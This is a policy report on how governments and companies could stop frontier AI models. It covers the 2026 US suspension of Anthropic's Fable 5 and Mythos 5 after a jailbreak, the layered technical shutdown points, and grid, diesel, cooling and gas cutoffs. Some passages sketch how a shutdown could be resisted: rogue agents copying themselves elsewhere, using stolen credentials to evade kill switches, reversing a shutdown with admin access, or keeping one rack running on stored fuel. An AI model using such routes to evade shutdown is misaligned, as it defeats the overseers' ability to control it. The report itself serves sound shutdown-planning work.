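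The revised text has a drafting mistake. The duty to tell a company about its right to go to court should refer to the subsection on closing premises, but after renumbering it refers to the one on prison terms. The Lords could easily fix this later. A bigger obstacle is that Grand Committee can change a bill only if everyone present agrees, so a single opponent can block an amendment at that stage.

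### The European Union and China

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict access to it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also demand safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concerns about risks across the EU. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

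The Commission's power under the EU AI Act is closer to a product recall than to an emergency stop. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the act sets no deadline in hours. The power covers models on the European market, so it would do little about a training run in another country or a model that a foreign company used only internally. Once the act's rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, those systems must also have a "stop" button or similar procedure, to be used by the person overseeing the system rather than by the Commission.

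Chinese rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations or if the violations are serious. The rules apply to services for the public in China and exempt research that a company has not yet made public. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular region during a major public-security incident, if the State Council approves.

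The Chinese government sometimes acts without a law that specifically authorizes what it does. It cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months in 2009 and 2010, years before the Cybersecurity Law existed. The 2021 ban on bitcoin mining likewise began with a short committee statement. An AI company in China would therefore have little reason to expect a gap in the law to protect it from a shutdown. An American company can challenge a shutdown order in court on the grounds that no law authorizes it, which gives the company better protection against abuse and gives the government a stronger reason to define its powers before an emergency.

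## Stopping a model through its developer and cloud providers

When people use a model over the internet, its developer can usually carry out a shutdown order fastest, because it controls who has access. The clearest example is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. The company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and by about 10 p.m. neither model was available to customers anywhere.

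### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

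Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

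On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., the government telephoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The deadline passed with the models still online. The often-quoted 90 minutes came from that phone call. The legal order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived almost three hours after the deadline. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

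Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows that AWS told customers at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly four hours and 40 minutes after the letter. The technical work may have taken less time, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still discussing the letter's meaning with Lutnick that evening.

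### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including foreign nationals on its own staff. It did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down, but the requirement took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The developer could comply that evening only by cutting off all its users, because it could not sort them by citizenship. An internet address suggests which country a user is in, and a payment card suggests where the user banks, but neither reveals citizenship. A French engineer living in Boston looks like any other customer there. Business customers are even harder to sort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies had connected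 the models to internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. In such cases the developer may see only the company's account, not the employee who typed the question.

Officials apparently expected the letter to take the models offline. When Amodei realised that it would, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the practical effect "a global kill switch", although the order itself was about exports.

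### The two sides' accounts

The government argued that the jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous and that Anthropic would not deal with it. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official describing the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter,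 and said that no such review was required.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. The company also objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

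Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. Anthropic therefore has the better-documented case on what the jailbreak could do. Officials also had a broader worry. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it fixed the problem.

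### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the approved group included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline.

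Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

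Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, however, a tester tried several regions through one of Amazon's interfaces and each time got a response that the model did not exist.

Some websites wrongly date the return to June 18. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 came back that day with nationality checks, but later withdrew the claim and noted that both models were still offline on June 22. If the report had been true, Anthropic would have built a way to exclude foreigners in only six days, and a much narrower suspension would have been possible.

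### What the suspension left untouched

The case is good evidence that a cooperative company can end access to two models within hours. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The company had strong reasons to obey, since it faced criminal penalties and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Nobody closed a data centre, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the company could use the idle accelerators to serve them. Nobody deleted the weights, and *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) describes the restored Fable 5 as the same model as before, with updated classifiers. The order also left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models internally. No operator defied the government by trying to keep the service running.

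Stopping a model completely can take much longer than cutting off its users, because ending customer access doesn't stop the copies running in the developer's own tests and training. OpenAI needed nine days to do this after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, partly because it was still investigating and partly because it had to stop those internal copies.

### How a request reaches an accelerator

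A developer or cloud company can interrupt a model at several points between the user and the chips. Suppose a travel agency in Lyon has built Fable 5 into its booking assistant through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers access to many companies' models. When a tourist asks about trains to Turin, the request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The agency's software sends the question to a web address at AWS, together with the model's name and a key, a secret code that identifies the agency's account.
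2. A server called a gateway checks that the key is valid and that the account may use the model, has paid its bills and is within its usage limits.
3. Routing software picks a group of machines that have the model loaded and free capacity.
4. Classifiers check the question and can refuse it before the model starts.
5. The accelerators calculate the answer a few letters at a time, and it travels back to Lyon. Classifiers can still cut it off halfway.

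Because of the third step, one service can use machines in many places. AWS lists several names that customers can use to call Fable 5. One keeps the request in a chosen region, another lets AWS use any suitable region in the United States, and a third lets it use regions around the world. The agency does not need to know which building processed the request.

Two other programs run in the background. A scheduler assigns models to machines, and the control plane starts and stops the machines.

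The agency never receives the weights. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, a user sends a prompt and gets back an answer. Once the service stops, the agency has nothing to run on its own computers. The developer of a hosted model therefore has far more control than the developer of an open-weight model.

Who cuts off access to a model depends on how the customer buys it. AWS offered Fable 5 both through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). At launch, Bedrock had the model in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, while Claude Platform covered North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific (Channy, 2026). According to Amazon's Bedrock documentation, Amazon keeps the models in accounts that their developers cannot enter. Anthropic could therefore cut off its own service directly, but it had to ask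 Amazon to cut off access through Bedrock. Amazon agreed that evening. If a cloud company refused, the developer would have to enforce its contract, or the government would have to send a second order.

Companies further down the chain don't need to do anything for a shutdown to take effect. Netlify, a web-hosting company, passes its customers' requests on to AI models. Its requests to Fable 5 began to fail, and it posted a notice the next morning, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The notice was marked "resolved" on June 15, more than two weeks before the model returned, so officials who want to confirm a shutdown should test the service instead of trusting status pages.

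### Five places to stop a model

| Point of control | What the operator does | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Suspends a customer, or removes the model from what the customer may use | The model, for everyone else |
| Key | Cancels the code that a program or agent uses | Anything with a different key |
| Routing | Stops sending requests to the model | Copies already loaded, including internal ones |
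| Job scheduling | Sets the number of copies to zero, or cancels a training run | The machines, which can do other work |
| Machines | Switches them off through the control plane | Machines elsewhere; saved weights survive |

Account controls are the most precise because they can cut off one customer without affecting others. Some weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. An account rule can also block a whole model. On July 17, a mistaken rule requiring usage credits for Fable 5 stopped people from selecting the model in the Claude app, Anthropic's coding tool and other products. Anthropic applied a fix within 16 minutes and closed the incident after 71, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026).

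Revoking keys is more useful against AI agents, which need them to reach email, databases and other systems. Scribner describes a product from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft promises that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can only be true of credentials the product knows about, so an agent could still use a password it had stolen from somewhere else.

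Routing is the natural place to end public access to a model everywhere, because nearly every customer request passes through it. Anthropic's statements about June 12 refer to removing access, which it could have done through account rules or routing without unloading the model from any accelerator. However, an agent running inside the developer's own network may not use the public gateway, in which case cutting off customers would not affect it.

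To stop the computing itself, the operator has to use the scheduler, the software that keeps workloads running. If it is set to maintain 500 copies of a model and a rack loses power, it will normally try to start the missing copies on other machines. Unplugging racks one at a time could therefore cause the copies to restart on other racks, so the operator should first set the number of copies to zero. The scheduler may also automatically restart an interrupted training run from its last checkpoint.

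Switching off machines through the control plane is the bluntest method but requires the least knowledge. A cloud company can stop every machine in a customer's account without knowing which model is on them, so this method is useful when the customer is unwilling to help or doesn't realise that anything is wrong. However, it also stops the customer's other programs, which could include software that handles a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

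All five methods work only if the right people still control the software. A person or AI system with an administrator's password can reverse a shutdown as easily as order one. If an intruder had the password, staff would have to lock the intruder out before they could rely on the scheduler or the control plane.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also changed when staff must pause an agent. Its monitoring now alerts them when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Scribner. Under this rule, the staff who let the test continue on June 27 would have had to justify doing so. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although a company can tune such an estimate to an attack it already understands.

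### What two cloud failures revealed

Cloud companies spread their machines over many regions partly so that a fire or power cut in one place cannot stop everything. The regions still share some software, and faults in that software caused two large failures in 2025.

The first began on June 12, 2025, at Google Cloud. Google's incident report traces it to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's limits, much like the gateway in the Lyon example. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added a new check that could not handle blank fields. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific Time, a policy update with blank fields went into the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control then crashed in region after region, and customers' requests to Google Cloud and office products such as Gmail began to fail.

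Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built in a "red button" to turn off the new check, and finished deploying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the failure began. Most regions recovered soon afterwards. The large region in Iowa took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Some products had problems for several hours more.

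One bad entry in a shared database thus disrupted services on several continents in less time than it took air traffic controllers to clear the US airspace. An operator who wanted to block a model worldwide could deliberately use the same kind of channel. A skilled team that already had the button and urgently wanted it to work needed 40 minutes to push the change to every region.

Amazon's failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific Time on October 19, 2025, in Northern Virginia, AWS's oldest region. Amazon attributes it to a timing error between two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses. One copy deleted the address records that the other had just put in place, leaving an important database, DynamoDB, with no address. The database still worked, but other programs could not find it. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but by then the system that starts new machines had fallen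 so far behind that it did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. Amazon dates the end of the event to 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began.

This failure is weaker evidence of worldwide control than Google's, because most of the damage stayed in one region. A few effects spread further. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an Amazon data-analysis service, could not log in with certain credentials in any region, because the software checked those credentials in Virginia. A company can easily overlook shared controls like this in its own systems until they fail.

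Anthropic's own services have similar dependencies on a smaller scale, since products that look separate to users run largely on the same underlying service. On July 21, 2026, a single fault caused errors with Fable 5 in the Claude app, the developer console, the programming interface, the coding tool and the Cowork product. The company closed the incident after 48 minutes, according to its *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports a failure on June 23 that affected several models across the same five products.

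### Why an outage is weaker evidence than a shutdown

In both large outages, customers mainly lost the ability to log in, make requests and start new machines. The machines they had already started mostly kept running. Google reported no impact on rented computing infrastructure already in use, and Amazon reported that existing virtual machines stayed healthy, although some lost connections to other services. A training run already under way could have continued if it didn't need any of the broken services.

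A broken control plane can hinder a shutdown, because the operator loses the most convenient way to switch a cluster off. Deliberately crashing the control plane would therefore be a poor substitute for using it to shut the cluster down.

Outages are also incomplete, though users hardly notice. If 95% of requests fail, people give up and the press reports that the service is down, but a government trying to stop a dangerous model would still have to deal with the copies answering the other 5%. In an accidental outage, nobody has a reason to look for surviving copies, so there is little public information about how many there were.

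Most customers also wait out a short outage, because moving to another provider would take longer than the repair. A shutdown that lasted months would push them to move, as China's ban did with bitcoin miners, but neither failure lasted long enough to test this. Each failure involved only one cloud company, whereas Fable 5 was available through at least three, in addition to Anthropic's own service.

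A willing cloud company could probably stop a model more completely than either accidental outage did, because the engineers who work to restore service during an outage would instead be keeping it off. They could disable accounts, routing and schedulers in turn and check that each step had worked.

After Service Control failed, Google promised to redesign it to "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. This would make another accidental worldwide stop less likely, so future accidents may provide less evidence of what a deliberate stop could do. Google's staff could still use a working Service Control to refuse requests on purpose.

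## Cutting the electricity

If nobody who controls the software can or will stop a model, officials can try to cut the power to the building. Colgan and colleagues call this "at best a weak backstop". Besides the legal obstacles, they point out that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Engineers build these sites to survive power cuts, and the equipment would react the same way to one ordered by a government.

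### From the power line to the chip

A large data centre usually receives electricity over two or more high-voltage lines, so that it can keep running if one fails. The lines end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The current then passes through a transfer switch, which connects the building either to the grid or to its own generators. After the switch, it reaches the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that takes over immediately if the incoming power falters. Cables then carry the power to distribution panels and on to the racks.

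| Switch | Who can open it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers on the incoming lines | The utility | The site moves to batteries, then generators |
| The site's main breaker | The data-centre operator | The same |
| Transfer switch | Automatic controls or the site's engineers | With neither source connected, the batteries last a few minutes |
| UPS output breaker | The site's engineers | Everything behind that UPS stops at once |
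| Panel or rack breaker | The site's staff, sometimes a tenant | One rack or row stops |

The utility controls only the breakers on the incoming lines. The switches that stop the chips immediately are all inside the building, so officials need either a cooperative operator or their own people on site who know the equipment.

Opening the utility's breakers is fairly simple. Control rooms can open many of them remotely through an industrial control system called SCADA. If a site has no remote switch, the utility may send staff to open the equipment by hand, according to a draft emergency procedure from PJM (2026), which runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. The utility has to open every line into the site, because one remaining line may keep part of it running.

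### The first seconds and minutes

In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, describes how a data centre keeps running without losing a single transaction when its supply fails. An electronic switch reacts in less than a sixtieth of a second, the batteries take over, and a signal goes out to start the generators.

The batteries may be central units of 2–5 megawatts (MW) or small units of 3–4 kilowatts inside each rack, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the technical rules for the continent's grids. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning wheel, which supplies power until the diesel generators start, typically in 10 to 15 seconds. The generators can carry the whole site within about a minute.

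The batteries therefore only need to run for a short time. A commenter on Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*, who appears to have industry experience, says they last four to five minutes. The commenter adds that some new inference sites have no generators, because another site can answer the requests. If the utility cut power to a site like that, computing there would stop within minutes. This is only one person's account, but leaving out generators makes economic sense for a company that already runs copies of its model in several places.

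Other sites have generators for only part of their load. Texas counts a plant as backup generation if it can serve at least half of a site's demand, according to a summary of state law by COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas programme. A site that barely meets this definition would lose up to half its machines if its grid supply were cut. Its operator could shut down other work and keep a dangerous model running.

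### What happened in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's densest concentration of data centres, and faults on its grid have shown what happens when many data centres disconnect at the same time.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then, as designed, tried several times to reconnect it. The fault was still there each time, so the area's voltage dropped sharply six times in 82 seconds, never for more than 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC found that all of it belonged to data centres and that utilities had disconnected none of it.

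The data centres had disconnected from the grid automatically. Some had controls that switched the site to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. Around 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours.

A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a wire on another 230,000-volt line pulled out of its metal sleeve. The sleeve had overheated, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. The protective equipment again worked correctly and tried to reconnect the line. Within half a minute, data centres drawing 2,970 MW had switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the local grid, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect about a minute later.

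Early reports put the total at just over 3,000 MW. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) revised it to about 3,800 MW. The two waves add up to slightly more, perhaps because some sites had already begun to return. The event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history, and the load transferred was about three times what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. The customers moved back to the grid within 30 minutes.

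Both events are good evidence that data centres can survive disconnection. They dropped off the grid in seconds, without warning, and some ran on their own power for hours. But the reviews focus on the grid and don't establish how many buildings switched to their own power without trouble. Neither event tested what happens after two days, when a site needs more fuel.

The events also show why a utility would hesitate to disconnect a group of data centres all at once. A power system has to produce almost exactly as much electricity as its customers use. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the generators speed up and the frequency rises above 60 cycles a second. Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. PJM warns that such spikes can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. According to NERC, engineers have traditionally prepared the grid for the sudden loss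 of a big power station, but not for the loss of this much demand.

The grid has coped so far. The frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second in 2024 and 60.092 in 2026, and in 2026 PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. The local utility, Dominion, also had to disconnect equipment that normally supports the voltage. But the two main clusters in Northern Virginia can draw about 4,250 and 2,190 MW at their peaks. If a government cut off both at once, it could cause a surge 1.7 times as big as the one in July 2026.

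Disconnecting the clusters in stages would remove most of this danger. If the utility cut off 1,000 MW every ten minutes, roughly the time PJM needed to recover from a much larger loss, it would have both clusters off the grid in about an hour. That delay matters little if the sites then run on diesel for a day or more. A single misbehaving AI system is also likely to be in one building, and the grid can easily lose one 100 MW customer.

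### How long the diesel lasts

A generator burns about 0.27 litres of diesel for each kilowatt-hour it produces. For a site that draws 100 MW, including cooling:

100 MW × 24 hours = 2,400 megawatt-hours a day

2,400,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.27 litres = 648,000 litres a day

648,000 ÷ 30,000 litres per tanker ≈ 22 tankers a day

After a power cut, the site therefore needs a tanker about every 65 minutes. Officials could stop the deliveries without entering the building, by instructing the fuel suppliers or having the police turn trucks back at the gate. The site would then have only the fuel in its tanks. The Slashdot reader says most providers store enough for 24 to 48 hours, and a widely used design standard from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, sets a minimum of 12 hours.

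Those hours assume the whole site is running, but an operator who wanted to hold out would shut down most of the machines. The next table shows how long the same fuel would last at full load, at a tenth of full load, and with only one rack running, which uses 130 kilowatts including its cooling.

| Fuel in the tanks | Full load | A tenth of full load | One rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 324,000 litres | 12 hours | 5 days | 1 year |
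| 648,000 litres | 1 day | 10 days | 2 years |
| 1,296,000 litres | 2 days | 20 days | 4 years |

The figures in the last column are too high, because big generators waste fuel at very low loads and diesel spoils in storage. The operator would need a small generator to get close to them. Still, a single rack is enough to keep a model running.

Stopping fuel deliveries should therefore end a large training run within about two days and most commercial serving at the site soon afterwards, but a single copy of a model might keep running for months. Even two days may be too long if the system can spread. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) raises the concern that a rogue agent might copy itself elsewhere before officials could get a court order. The fuel in the tanks would give it more time, so officials would want to cut the site's network links first.

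Diesel is much less useful to the largest sites. Colossus 2's computing equipment draws 1,246 MW, and generators supplying that much power would burn 8 million litres a day, which is 269 tankers, or one every five and a half minutes. A company could perhaps store enough for a day, but it would struggle to organise that many deliveries for a week, even with the government's help. Cutting the grid supply is therefore a stronger threat to a gigawatt-scale training cluster than to a medium-sized site, as long as the cluster has no other source of power.

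### Emergency buttons and cooling

People inside the building can stop the machines much faster. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button near the exit, mainly to protect firefighters from live equipment. Pressing it disconnects the computers from both the grid and the UPS, so the batteries and generators can't keep them running. Owners install the button partly because the US electrical code allows simpler wiring in rooms that have one.

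A button normally covers one room or zone, so someone shutting down a large site has to go from hall to hall. Some owners avoid the buttons, or put them under covers, because an accidental press can be very expensive. A deliberate press can be very expensive too. In April 2007, a contractor with a grudge pressed the button at the California grid operator's data centre and shut down its computers. An abrupt stop also loses any training progress since the last checkpoint.

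Stopping the cooling would also stop the machines. Suppose a 100-kilowatt rack has 50 litres of water in its cooling loop. Heating that water by 20°C takes about 4.2 megajoules, which the rack gives off in 42 seconds. If the water stopped carrying heat away, the chips would soon slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage. Backup batteries or generators would prevent this only if they also powered the pumps.

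Operators therefore usually put the pumps on backup power too. But the large chillers may need several minutes to restart after an interruption, so some sites keep tanks of cold water to provide cooling in the meantime. NERC notes that cooling equipment is itself sensitive to voltage dips. In a review of lessons from cryptocurrency mines, PJM (2026) says that how cooling systems get through such dips still needs to be better coordinated.

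Some sites also depend on the public water supply because they cool their equipment by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 100 MW site that relied entirely on evaporation would use 3.6 million litres a day. Delivering that much water would take 120 tankers a day, over five times as many as the site would need for diesel. Closing the water main could therefore stop such a site sooner than cutting off its fuel deliveries. It would have very little effect on a site that circulates the same water in a closed loop and cools it with fans, as many new AI data centres do.

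Some evidence suggests that these weaknesses are real. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that a data centre in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. In a shutdown, staff could cause the same kind of outage deliberately by turning off the pumps. This would be clumsier than using the UPS breakers, but it might be useful if someone had locked officials out of the electrical rooms and the cooling plant stood outside.

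### Sites that make their own electricity

Utilities can take years to connect a large data centre, so some companies generate electricity on the site, mostly from natural gas. This electricity, called behind-the-meter power, doesn't pass through the utility's meter or the public grid, so the utility can't shut it off.

Axios cites two estimates of how much on-site power is planned. The research firm Cleanview counts 59 data centres that plan to build their own power supply, totalling about 90 gigawatts. Occam Edge, which analyses infrastructure risks, counts 12 projects in which on-site power would be the main supply, with 10.6 gigawatts announced. Much of this may never be built. Energy investor Jigar Shah expects most of the optimistic forecasts to fail, and an official in New Mexico rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus, which could delay the project for years. For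 now, disconnection from the grid remains relevant to most large sites.

A site that generates its own power still depends on the pipeline that usually delivers its gas. Colossus 2 received around 300,000 million British thermal units of gas a day by late November, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Pipeline feeding xAI’s Colossus 2 data center vents 219 tonnes*. If its turbines convert a third of that heat into electricity, they produce about 1.2 gigawatts, nearly the same as Epoch AI's estimate of the computing equipment's power draw. A site can't store gas on that scale, so closing a nearby valve would probably stop the turbines long before a diesel site of any size ran out of fuel.

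Pipelines already have valves that can shut off the gas. On October 5, the safety system at a compressor station a few miles from Colossus 2 lost pressure. The station's isolation valves closed, and it released 219 tonnes of gas into the air over 20 minutes. The owner said the system worked as designed. In a shutdown, the pipeline company would need to close the branch to the data centre without interrupting supply to its other customers, and engineers would want much less gas to escape.

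But cutting the gas has the same problem as cutting the grid, because sites with turbines also have backups. When an off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators. The operator of Colossus 2 also has an agreement to take almost a gigawatt from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, and plans to replace the site's temporary turbines with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. Officials would then have to close the pipeline, disconnect the site from the grid and stop diesel deliveries at roughly the same time. If they left either the pipeline or the grid connected, the site could run nearly everything on it.

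### Rules for reducing demand in grid emergencies

US grid operators are building something close to an emergency stop for data centres, but its only purpose is to save electricity for other customers during shortages, so the operators don't object if the computers keep running on diesel generators.

PJM wrote its procedure during a winter storm in January 2026. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes a January 26 order that let PJM call on backup generators at data centres and other large customers as a last resort. PJM (2026) later asked utilities how much demand, in megawatts, they could move to backup generation and how quickly, and scheduled a drill for May 19. A real emergency came before the drill. On May 17, with a heatwave approaching and many power stations closed for maintenance, PJM expected reserves of less than 5,800 MW against demand of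 about 135,000 MW.

Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, asked the energy secretary to permit the use of backup generators and to "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centres from the grid, so that they would switch to backup power automatically. A government would disconnect data centres the same way in an AI emergency, but it would also need to keep the generators from starting. The energy department issued an order the next day, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), which also notes that backup generation had already been used in February during an emergency in Florida.

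Under PJM's June draft of the procedure, PJM would call all the affected transmission companies at once over a dedicated line and give each a number of megawatts. They would pass the instruction to local distribution companies, which would contact the data centres, and the sites would have to be on backup power within 15 minutes of the first call. The draft seems to retreat from Bryson's request, since edits replace several mentions of disconnecting the sites with mentions of the sites "operating" on backup generation. That leaves more of the work to the data centres, so it is only useful if they are willing to help.

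Further orders followed in June and October. PJM's June request to the Department of Energy covered batteries and every other kind of standby power. When the October order came out, the department estimated that the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). PJM's alert that week did not require customers to do anything, so the October order is no evidence that the 15-minute target is realistic.

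Texas has gone further by making some of these arrangements permanent. Under Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, the grid operator, ERCOT, can respond to an emergency by having utilities tell large customers with backup generators to either use them or reduce their demand on the grid. If the emergency reaches the later stage called firm load shed, utilities start cutting off customers to save the grid. According to the law firm Pillsbury, utilities must have the equipment and procedures to cut large sites' electricity use at that stage. This requirement covers only sites connected after December 31, 2025, so older data centres remain exempt.

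In August 2026, PJM proposed a similar scheme for new customers of at least 50 MW that don't bring their own power supply. Under its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), these customers would have to reduce their demand before anyone else loses power. The cuts could begin in June 2027, and the customers would receive compensation, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

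| Rule | Which sites | What they must do | Does backup generation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's emergency procedure | Data centres with backup, under a federal order | Leave the grid within 15 minutes | Yes |
| Texas, earlier stage | Large customers with backup | Start their generators or cut demand | Yes |
| Texas, firm load shed | Large non-critical sites connected after 2025 | Accept a cut in grid supply | They may keep running on it |
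| Texas, voluntary service | Sites of 75 MW or more | Cut demand or switch when asked | Yes |
| PJM's August proposal | New sites of 50 MW or more without their own supply | Cut demand before other customers | Yes |

According to Utility Dive, the voluntary Texas service pays customers to be flexible. A data centre can comply with every rule in the table without switching off any accelerators if its generators can power the whole site.

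The equipment and contacts would still be useful in an AI emergency. PJM wants to create a register of each large site's location, size, backup generation and fuel type. With that information, officials could estimate how long a site could run without grid power and decide whether to call a fuel supplier or a pipeline company. With the register and the 15-minute call, they would also know whom to contact at the utility. Someone at the site would still have to confirm that the generators were off.

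Some features of these schemes would make a forced shutdown harder. PJM's procedure can give customers a day's notice of a possible cut. Operators can use that time to test their generators, but one that wanted to resist a shutdown could also use it to fill its fuel tanks. Under the August proposal, control would also be divided, with PJM setting the size of the reduction for each area and states and distribution companies deciding which customers to cut, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. PJM says that it has no authority to cut power to these sites itself and would need the states to cooperate.

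Companies have also tried to limit how much of a site's demand the rules cover. In a Texas case over a data centre beside a wind farm, the developers argued that regulators could make them offset only the generating capacity the project took from the grid. ERCOT replied that companies could then put a token generator next to an enormous data centre and keep most of its demand outside the rules. The state's utility commission sided with ERCOT on July 24, 2026, according to White & Case.

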